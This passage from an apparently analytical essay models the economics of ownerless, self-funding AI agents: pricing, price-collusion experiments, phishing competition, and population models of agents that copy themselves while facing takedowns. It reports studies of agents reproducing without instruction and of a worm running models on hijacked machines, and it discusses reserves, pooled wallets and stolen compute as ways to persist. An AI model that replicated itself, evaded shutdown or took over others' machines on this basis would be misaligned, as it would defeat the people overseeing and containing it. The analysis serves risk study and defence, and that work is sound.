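
For example, in the $200 job from the discussion of legal identity, inference cost the firm $16 and the agent $16.80. After card fees, the firm breaks even at a price of $16.79.

| Seller | Keeps at a price of $200 | Keeps at a price of $16.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered firm | $177.90 | $0 |
| Agent, paid through escrow | $173.20 | −$0.85 |
| Agent, new-seller discount | $168.20 | −$1.26 |
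| Agent, 50% discount for distrust | $83.20 | −$8.41 |

Even the most distrusted agent makes a good profit at $200 a job, but an agent with a small disadvantage loses money at $16.79. With $3,000 in reserve and a loss of $1.26 per job, it could do about 2,400 jobs before running out of money. The agent's possible tax advantage also disappears at that price, because a firm that makes no profit owes no tax on profits.

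### Would firms really be cheaper?

Firms have access to the same models, but the $16.79 doesn't include the cost of their staff. The agent with the new-seller discount breaks even at a market price of $18.14. At that price, a firm has $1.31 per job left after inference and card fees to cover all its other costs. If it pays one person $160 a day, that person has to handle at least 122 jobs a day to cover that wage. An agent facing a 50% discount needs a market price of $33.60 to break even, and at that price the firm's employee has to handle only ten jobs a day.

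A firm that has a person check its work might therefore be more expensive than the agent. An 11-minute check, like those for the Remote Labor Index, would cost $3.67 at $20 an hour. But customers would probably pay more for work that a person had checked. The inequality most threatens an agent whose work a program can check, because a firm can then do thousands of jobs with hardly any staff. But such work is also the easiest for an unknown agent to do reliably and to sell through escrow.

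Many firms can run the same open-weight models and sell a nearly identical product. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies selling access to models grew from 27 to 90 during 2025. More than 20 of them sold some of the same open models, and competition pushed prices down. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI industry, predicts that competition will push the price of inference towards its marginal cost even for the leading labs, unless they find ways to make their products different.

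### What could keep the price up

Demirer and colleagues also found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens. Many customers evidently care about qualities that benchmarks don't measure, and sellers who can offer them don't have to match the lowest price.

If customers pay extra for a known name, that mostly helps established firms, because an anonymous agent can't charge the extra. The agent gains only when the firms' margins are wide enough for it to undercut them by more than that extra amount.

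Scarce data or skills could help an agent more directly. An agent that had spent months learning one industry's odd file formats might do work that the same model without that knowledge couldn't. But the knowledge would probably be stored in text files, and a rival that obtained them could do the same work immediately. A firm with private customer records is in a stronger position.

Rivals may also be slow to arrive. An agent that had the spreadsheet market to itself for 90 days would make about $10,700, enough to pay its running costs for another 15 months. English privateers made unusually large profits in the late 1620s because raiding was dangerous and few people knew how much treasure Spain was shipping. Newcomers competed those profits away within four years. Copying an agent would take much less time than building a ship, so an agent would do best in a market that nobody else had noticed.

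Firms avoid some markets because they are too small or disreputable, such as a niche worth $5 a day or the trade in stolen passwords. The cost-handicap argument is much weaker there, although other ownerless agents could enter. An agent running on stolen computing power could also undercut firms that pay for theirs, but slow hardware would limit how much it could sell.

Growing demand is a weaker reply. If twice as many customers wanted spreadsheets checked at every price, the market would have room for about twice as many agents, and each would still earn roughly its running cost. Demand also may not grow that much. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company selling a model cut its price by 10%, use of the model rose by only slightly more than 10%, so spending hardly changed. Some of that extra use probably came from customers switching from rival sellers, which suggests a smaller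 response across the whole market.

### Experiments in which agents set prices

Sellers could also keep prices high by not undercutting each other. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), pairs of sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper seller won every customer. Most ordinary pricing algorithms ended up charging close to cost. Language models that were given the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round kept prices well above cost. But models that were given summaries of their own profits and updated their prices only occasionally moved towards the competitive price.

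More sellers make this kind of restraint harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with agents told to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Two patient agents could stay well above the competitive price, but a patient agent paired with one that cared only about immediate profit managed just 10%. These experiments fixed the number of sellers, whereas with free entry a high price would attract more of them. An enforced minimum price would have a similar problem. Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that if a copy costs $10 a year and the going wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden copies.

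In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) built a simulated freelance market in which agents bid for jobs, acquired skills and earned reputations. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, the average winning bid fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61%. In one test with eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B earned the most by bidding low. Its average winning bid was 55% of the budget, and it won 93% of the time.

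Agents in the simulation paid nothing for computing and no new agents could enter, so it can't show whether prices would fall all the way to cost. It suggests that agents with good reputations have an advantage over newcomers. An agent that can do several jobs at once doesn't have to turn customers away, so when all the jobs were alike, the agents with the best reputations took most of them. With 64 types of job, the work was spread much more evenly, so a newcomer would have a better chance in a specialised niche than in a large market for one kind of job.

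### A small economy of agents

In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang studied whether agents would develop trade and politics without being told to. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents and lasting up to 25 days. Agents started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 per model call, and normally dropped out at zero. They could earn more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each world offered three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

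The agents lent each other energy, campaigned for office and traded votes for access to puzzles. In the 12 main worlds they made 86 transfers, some of which kept a nearly bankrupt agent going for another day. In half of these worlds, an elected agent decided who got which puzzle, which increased inequality among the agents but left fewer puzzles unassigned.

The agents in those 12 worlds earned about a quarter of the energy they needed to support themselves, so they lasted 11 days on average. They earned 944 units by solving 62 puzzles, while their daily charges and 18,349 model calls came to about 3,840.

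Price competition can't explain this, because rewards were fixed. Six agents cost about 29 units a day, and the puzzles on offer were worth 70, but the agents solved too few of them. The worlds also had no customers or outside rivals, and agents couldn't copy themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents behave when resources are scarce than about what they could earn in a real market.

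### What happened to freelancers' pay

Freelancers have already had to compete with cheap AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Upwork which found that, after ChatGPT's release, freelancers offering writing services got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, which implies that pay per job fell by about 3%. Other studies found larger drops in work, and Chiu and colleagues cite falls of 21% and 17% in job postings.

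These falls don't seem to come from an increase in new sellers. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Upwork by Liu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, fewer new freelancers entered the text and coding markets and clients posted fewer jobs. Many clients were presumably using ChatGPT to do the work themselves, and an agent's customers could do the same.

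*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes how prices could fall further. Once clients use the same tools as the freelancer, they know how little time the work takes and base the price on that. These are freelancers' accounts, not measurements of prices, but they match what the theory predicts.

The 3% fall in pay per job left pay far above the cost of computing. But the models of that time could rarely finish a whole job, so this is weak evidence of what happens when they can. By contrast, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by OpenAI and Upwork, reports that budgets for AI-related fixed-price projects were about 52% larger than for other fixed-price projects in the same category and month. The AI-related projects combined tasks that clients had seldom bought together before, which makes them harder to turn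 into a standard product.

### Who gains when agents earn nothing

In the spreadsheet market, 83 agents take in about $2,000 a day, spend nearly all of it on computing, and keep about $40 between them. Customers pay about $2 per check, though many would have paid much more, and they gain nearly $5,000 a day in total.

The companies that sell the computing may not keep much of the $2,000 either, if new competitors can freely enter their market too. The money would then go to whoever owns something that others can't easily copy, such as a closed model, a chip factory or a power supply. Restrepo expects nearly all income eventually to go to the owners of computing. Epoch AI argues that land and energy would be the main limits in the long run. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence while humans lived well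 above it.

### Phishing as an overused common resource

Competition among thieves can be even harsher, because each theft leaves less for the others. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compared phishing to fishing in waters that anyone can enter. Victims take time to replace the money they lost, and they become more careful. Phishers keep joining until the average return from an hour of phishing equals its cost, which for a human is mainly the wage they could earn elsewhere.

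Suppose the first hour of phishing each month yields $40, and every 1,000 hours of phishing lowers the average yield by $4 an hour. The table compares open competition with a single gang that has all the victims to itself.

| Who is phishing | Cost per hour | Hours a month | Total stolen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gang | $10 | 3,750 | $93,750 | $56,250 |
| Anyone | $10 | 7,500 | $75,000 | $0 |
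| Anyone | $1 | 9,750 | $9,750 | $0 |

When phishing becomes ten times cheaper, phishers work 30% more hours and steal 87% less. The first phishers to automate earn a lot for a while. The earlier calculation, in which cheaper conversation raised a scammer's profit about 150-fold, assumed that no one else was targeting the same victims.

Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishing cost Americans about $61 million a year, one fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. That came to about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that another study had counted in an online criminal market. They warned that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Schneier's blog post *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (2012) quotes a later essay in which they describe a few criminals doing well while most struggle for low profits.

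An ownerless agent has some advantages in this competition. It has no better-paid job to give up, so it could keep phishing for $1 an hour after human phishers had quit. Its lack of a legal identity also matters less when no honest customer is involved. But a criminal gang can run the same model and already has ways to launder the money.

The analogy works best for mass phishing and spam, where thousands of people send similar messages to the same victims and almost anyone can join. It also partly fits the hunt for flaws in smart contracts, since only one thief can empty a contract. It fits business email compromise less well, because a convincing fake invoice may require knowledge of one company's suppliers. AI could also increase the amount there is to steal by letting scammers reach more people. The large incomes that Chainalysis found among AI-linked scams suggest that competition hasn't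 yet removed the profit for the most successful groups.

Herley and Florêncio also explain why an unprofitable business can stay crowded. Stories of easy money attract newcomers, who replace the phishers who quit, and experienced criminals may earn more by selling tools to these newcomers than by phishing. A rise in phishing is therefore poor evidence that phishing is profitable. The same could happen with agents if people keep launching new ones with a little starting money as old ones run out of money.

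## Population models: how fast and how far self-funding agents could grow

A self-funding agent that earns more than it spends can save the difference and use it to start a copy of itself. Let m be each agent's daily surplus, K the cost of starting a copy, and d the takedown rate, the share of running agents that others shut down each day. A population of N agents then has a surplus of mN a day, which pays for mN/K copies, and it loses dN agents. Its daily growth rate is

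g = m/K − d

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day, spends $10 and needs $200 to start a copy. With no takedowns, the $2 daily surplus lets the population grow by 2/200, or 1%, a day and double in about 70 days. The table starts with 100 such agents.

| Takedown rate per day | Growth per day | Doubling time | Agents after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70 days | 3,850 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 140 days | 620 |
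| 1% | 0 | never | 100 |
| 1.5% | −0.5% | never | 16 |

Growth depends on the ratio of m to K, so cheap agents don't necessarily grow more slowly. An agent with a surplus of 2 cents a day that needs $2 to start a copy multiplies as fast as the agent in the example.

Copying the files of a text-only agent costs almost nothing. Most of the $200 would be spent running the copy until it found its own customers, since it would gain nothing by sharing its parent's customers. Some copies would never find any. If only one in four succeeded, each successful copy would cost $800, and the doubling time would rise to about nine months.

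### Replication against takedown

Qu and colleagues expect a lineage of agents to persist when new copies appear faster than others can shut them down. Copies appear at a rate of m/K, so their condition amounts to

m > dK

In the example, an agent needs 100 days to save up for a copy. At a takedown rate of 1% a day, it also lasts 100 days on average, so it just manages to replace itself.

The product dK acts as an extra daily cost, here $2, so an agent can pay all its bills and still belong to a shrinking population. Thin margins also make agents easier to contain. If the surplus were 20 cents a day, shutting down one agent in 1,000 each day would stop growth.

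Takedowns would probably come in waves, because a single action could hit thousands of agents at once. *Personality self-replicators* lists several ways to stop such agents: hosting companies can close their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, financial firms can block their payments, and security experts can exploit flaws in the software that runs them. A population that grows 1% a day needs about 230 days to recover from losing 90% of its members, so a sweep of that size every seven months would prevent long-run growth.

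The essay gives no takedown rates. The closest precedent it cites is Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Human criminals ran it, so its return is weak evidence of how fast agents would recover on their own.

Researchers have started to test whether AI agents copy themselves under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a laboratory scenario in which an automated process keeps scaling down an agent's services to reclaim resources. Such a test can't measure the takedown rate on the real internet, which would depend on how hard hosting companies and police looked for agents.

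### How many agents could the market support?

Growth can't continue at 1% a day forever, because the agents would run out of customers. Biologists call the number of animals that a habitat can feed its carrying capacity, and *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (2022) applies the idea to simulated agents, dividing the resources that flow in by what each agent uses. For self-funding agents,

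carrying capacity = yearly income open to them / yearly cost per agent

If customers spend $100 million a year on work that such agents can get, and an agent costs $3,650 a year, the market can support about 27,000 agents. A population that started with one agent and grew by 1% a day would take nearly three years to approach that number. Costs and prices would change a great deal in that time.

Takedowns slow growth much more than they reduce the final number of agents. With a takedown rate of 0.5% a day, each agent has to earn $11 a day for the population to hold steady, so growth stops at about 24,900 agents. That is only 9% fewer than without takedowns, but the population takes twice as long to reach its final size. The takedown rate would have to exceed 1% a day to keep the population small permanently.

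Estimates of the income vary enormously. At the low end, the study by Ling and colleagues put independent x402 trade at $188,000 over 280 days. GOAT Network (2026), a company that promotes these payments, reports $1.2 million on the Base blockchain over 30 days in late May, while Bitquery counted $35.9 million there in August. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) cites Forsy's early estimate that worldwide "agent GDP" had reached $36 billion a year by July. The table converts each figure to a yearly rate, assuming that each agent costs $10 a day to run and that agents receive all the money.

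| Income figure | Per year | Agents it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, low estimate | $245,000 | 67 |
| GOAT Network, Base in May | $14.6 million | 4,000 |
| Bitquery, Base in August | $423 million | 116,000 |
| Forsy, all agents | $36 billion | 9.9 million |

The low estimate is the best guide to current x402 income, because it excludes payments within groups of linked wallets. The August total for Base includes ordinary shopping, and Forsy's estimate includes agents that work for companies. The $36 billion figure is very uncertain even as a measure of all agents, because PitchBook's own figures would give $200 billion (about 1% of $20 trillion of AI-exposed work).

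Headline payment totals can mislead even more. Bitquery's August total for all the blockchains it covered was $2.6 billion, which would support more than eight million agents at that rate, but most of it came from one contract for moving money between blockchains. That contract accounted for nearly all of the $2.33 billion recorded on a single blockchain.

Agents could also earn money outside x402, for example through freelance work or fraud. One percent of the $14 billion in cryptocurrency scam payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025 would support about 38,000 agents.

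### Cheaper computing and scarce chips

Cheaper computing can speed up growth, raise the carrying capacity or do neither, depending on what happens to prices. The table assumes that computing makes up the whole $10 daily cost and that a copy still costs $200 to start.

| Change | Daily income and cost per agent | Doubling time | Carrying capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 and $10 | 70 days | 27,000 |
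| Cost halves | $12 and $5 | 20 days | 55,000 |
| Cost and prices halve, customers buy the same amount of work | $6 and $5 | 140 days | 27,000 |
| Cost and prices halve, customers spend the same amount of money | $6 and $5 | 140 days | 55,000 |

If only the cost falls, the surplus rises from $2 to $7 and the population doubles every 20 days. That would be a brief opportunity, because rivals with the same cheap computing would soon cut their prices. Once prices have halved too, the surplus is only $1 and the population grows more slowly than it did at the start. (If starting a copy also becomes half as expensive, growth returns to 1% a day.)

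A shortage of chips could cancel the benefit. If everyone's demand for computing pushed the daily cost back up to $10, growth and carrying capacity would return to where they began. If the cost rose to $13, each agent would lose $1 a day, and the population would die out unless agents could charge more.

A population this size would have little effect on chip prices. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years. At $2 an hour, $100 million a year would rent about 5,700 chips around the clock, less than 0.04% of that total. With $36 billion a year, agents could rent about two million chips, enough to raise prices for everyone.

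*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) also concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of person-like AI systems by 2050, and that demand will matter more. But a self-funding agent may be unable to afford to rent a chip even when plenty are available.

### Do thin margins limit growth?

Thin margins slow a population's growth, and a margin of zero stops it, but neither shrinks the population by itself. The carrying capacity depends on total income, so a large market could support tens of thousands of agents that each barely cover their costs. If competition cut the surplus in the example from $2 to 20 cents a day, the doubling time would rise from 70 days to nearly two years, but existing agents could keep running.

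Bad luck is a bigger danger for them. If the daily surplus has mean m and standard deviation s, and the agent starts with a reserve of W, the chance that it ever runs out of money is approximately

exp(−2mW/s²)

The formula treats the agent's balance as a random walk that drifts upwards by m a day. It assumes that good and bad days are independent and that the agent never cuts its spending or pays for a copy. With no surplus, the agent is certain to go broke eventually.

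The table uses a standard deviation of $20. The last column is calculated for copies that each cost $100 to set up, plus the reserve in the third column, with no takedowns.

| Daily surplus | Chance of ever running out with $100 | Reserve needed to cut that chance to 1% | Population's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 61% | $921 | 708 days |
| $2 | 37% | $461 | 194 days |
| $5 | 8% | $184 | 39 days |

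A small surplus slows growth because the agent saves more slowly and each copy needs a bigger reserve. Raising the surplus from $1 to $5 makes the population grow 18 times as fast.

Agents could hold smaller reserves and accept that many copies will fail. In a crowded market, each failed copy leaves customers for the others, raising their income until they can afford to replace it. So even at its carrying capacity, a population could lose and replace many copies without shrinking much.

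### Pooling money

Agents can reduce the risk of going broke by sharing a wallet. Suppose ten agents each have a $1 surplus and a $100 reserve, and their luck is independent. With separate wallets, about six will eventually run out of money. If they pool their reserves, good days for some cover bad days for others, and the pool has only a 0.7% chance of ever running out.

That is also the chance that all ten separate agents would fail, so pooling doesn't make the lineage less likely to die out. It does keep all ten agents running instead of about four.

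The benefit is much smaller when the agents have bad days at the same time, as copies that sell the same service probably would. At a correlation of 0.5, the ten agents are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones, as in the trading example, and the pool has a 40% chance of running out. Adding more agents can't bring that chance below 37%.

The x402 market has already had one shock that would have hit every seller at once. According to BeInCrypto, daily payments fell from about 731,000 in December 2025 to 57,000 in February 2026, a drop of 92%. Speculation had inflated the December figure. If the example agent's income fell by the same proportion, from $12 to 96 cents a day, a $100 reserve would last 11 days, and pooling reserves with similar agents would not extend that because their incomes would fall too.

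A shared wallet also gives outsiders a single target. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer with access to it could withdraw the money, which would stop the agents from operating or copying themselves. They describe a compromise in which each agent keeps its own wallet and pays part of its surplus into another shared with the developer. They expect developers to prefer such arrangements to fully independent agents because the developers would profit. But if the developer took half of the $2 surplus, the doubling time would rise from 70 to 140 days.

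### Published population models

The most complete simulation of a self-funding population uses ordinary software rather than a language model. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a program that distributes free videos and rents its own server with Bitcoin, described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. Every 12 hours the program decides whether to extend its lease, start a copy or, if it is almost out of money, send what remains to the richest server in the fleet. It normally starts a copy only if it would have about 90 days' rent left for itself. They tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, with rent set at €98 per server per 30 days.

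In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, doubling about every five days, and all of them had shut down by day 153. The €10,000 could pay for only about 3,060 server-days, so adding servers made the money run out sooner.

In the other run, Dogariu and Pouwelse set the fleet's income at ten times its rent, partly because their simulated network lost about half of the payments. Over 510 days they recorded 268 births and 190 deaths. The fleet mostly stayed between 40 and 80 servers, but that range isn't evidence of a natural carrying capacity, because they cut off all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it at 40. They did this because their computer could handle only about 60 to 80 servers.

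Each copy also inherited a slightly altered level of caution, which set how much money it had to keep after copying itself. While servers had income, the less cautious ones made copies about 50% faster than the others, and they were no more likely to die when the income stopped. Income was so high that a server could quickly rebuild its savings, so this result is only weak evidence against keeping large reserves. Caution would probably matter more if income exceeded costs by only 10% or 20%.

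The simulation included no takedowns, though the fleet would be easy to take down. Every server checks the same code repository once a minute and runs any update it finds, so anyone who got into the repository's account could control them all. The fleet also rents its servers from a single marketplace. Its storage would cost about ten times the commercial rate, so it would need customers whose files nobody else will host.

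Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population that doesn't earn anything and grows by breaking into other people's computers. Over the time that one attempt takes, the population grows at the rate

κp(N) − μ

Here p(N) is the chance that N agents working together succeed, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost in the meantime. The formula has the same structure as m/K − d, but growth comes from successful break-ins instead of savings.

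When agents work alone, the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows. When they share discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463 agents.

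The critical size of 463 is very sensitive to the assumptions. If losses were a quarter higher, the group would need to succeed 25% of the time and the critical size would be about 2,900. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a framework for discussion and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near such a threshold. The published multi-agent results they cite for cybersecurity tasks involve at most 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

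The takeoff also depends on the assumption that a successful break-in adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. If a break-in instead yielded the same number of machines for 1,600 agents as for 16, the gain per agent would shrink as the group grew, and growth would eventually stop. Self-funding agents face a similar problem, because extra agents compete for the same customers.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language-model agents in a simulated world reproduced without being told to, and that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Because resources were abundant, the result suggests that agents might try to reproduce but doesn't show whether they could afford to. Shiller forecasts the number of "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals with little oversight, based on how many such systems people might choose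 to build. The forecast leaves out reproduction, which Shiller notes could lead to very large numbers.

### Which numbers are measured

Good data exist only for the running cost, which varies widely, from 17 cents a day on the build or die platform to $133 in the Bottleneck Labs trial. Evidence about the surplus comes mainly from failures, since no real-money trial has shown an agent covering all its costs. The $2 and the $20 standard deviation in the example are both guesses.

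The cost of copying files is well known, but there is no reliable record of what it costs to start a copy that goes on to support itself. Nobody has measured a takedown rate either. ASPERN counted 17,101 registered agents whose hosts no longer respond, but the count doesn't separate agents that somebody shut down from those that ran out of money or whose owners lost interest.

These gaps matter most for the growth rate, which is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If m/K is between 0.5% and 2% a day and the takedown rate is between 0.1% and 1% a day, the population could do anything from doubling every 36 days to halving every 139 days.

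### Growth without a margin

An agent that steals computing power can multiply without earning a surplus. If each agent took over a new machine every 50 days, and owners cleaned up 1% of the hijacked machines each day, the population would grow by 1% a day with no income at all. The number of poorly protected machines that could run the model would limit the population. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that researchers have built a test worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it compromises, so such agents are technically possible. The test doesn't show how fast they would spread against real defences.

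A large gift can also replace a surplus for a while. At $200 a copy, $10,000 would start 50 agents at once, while a population that began with one agent and grew by 1% a day would take about 13 months to reach 50. The gift would save profitable agents those 13 months without changing the carrying capacity, but unprofitable agents would still die out, as the fleet without income did.

Regular small gifts of starting money can sustain a population of agents indefinitely, even if none of them ever makes a sale. If people launched 20 agents a day and each lasted 50 days before its money ran out, about 1,000 would be running at any time.
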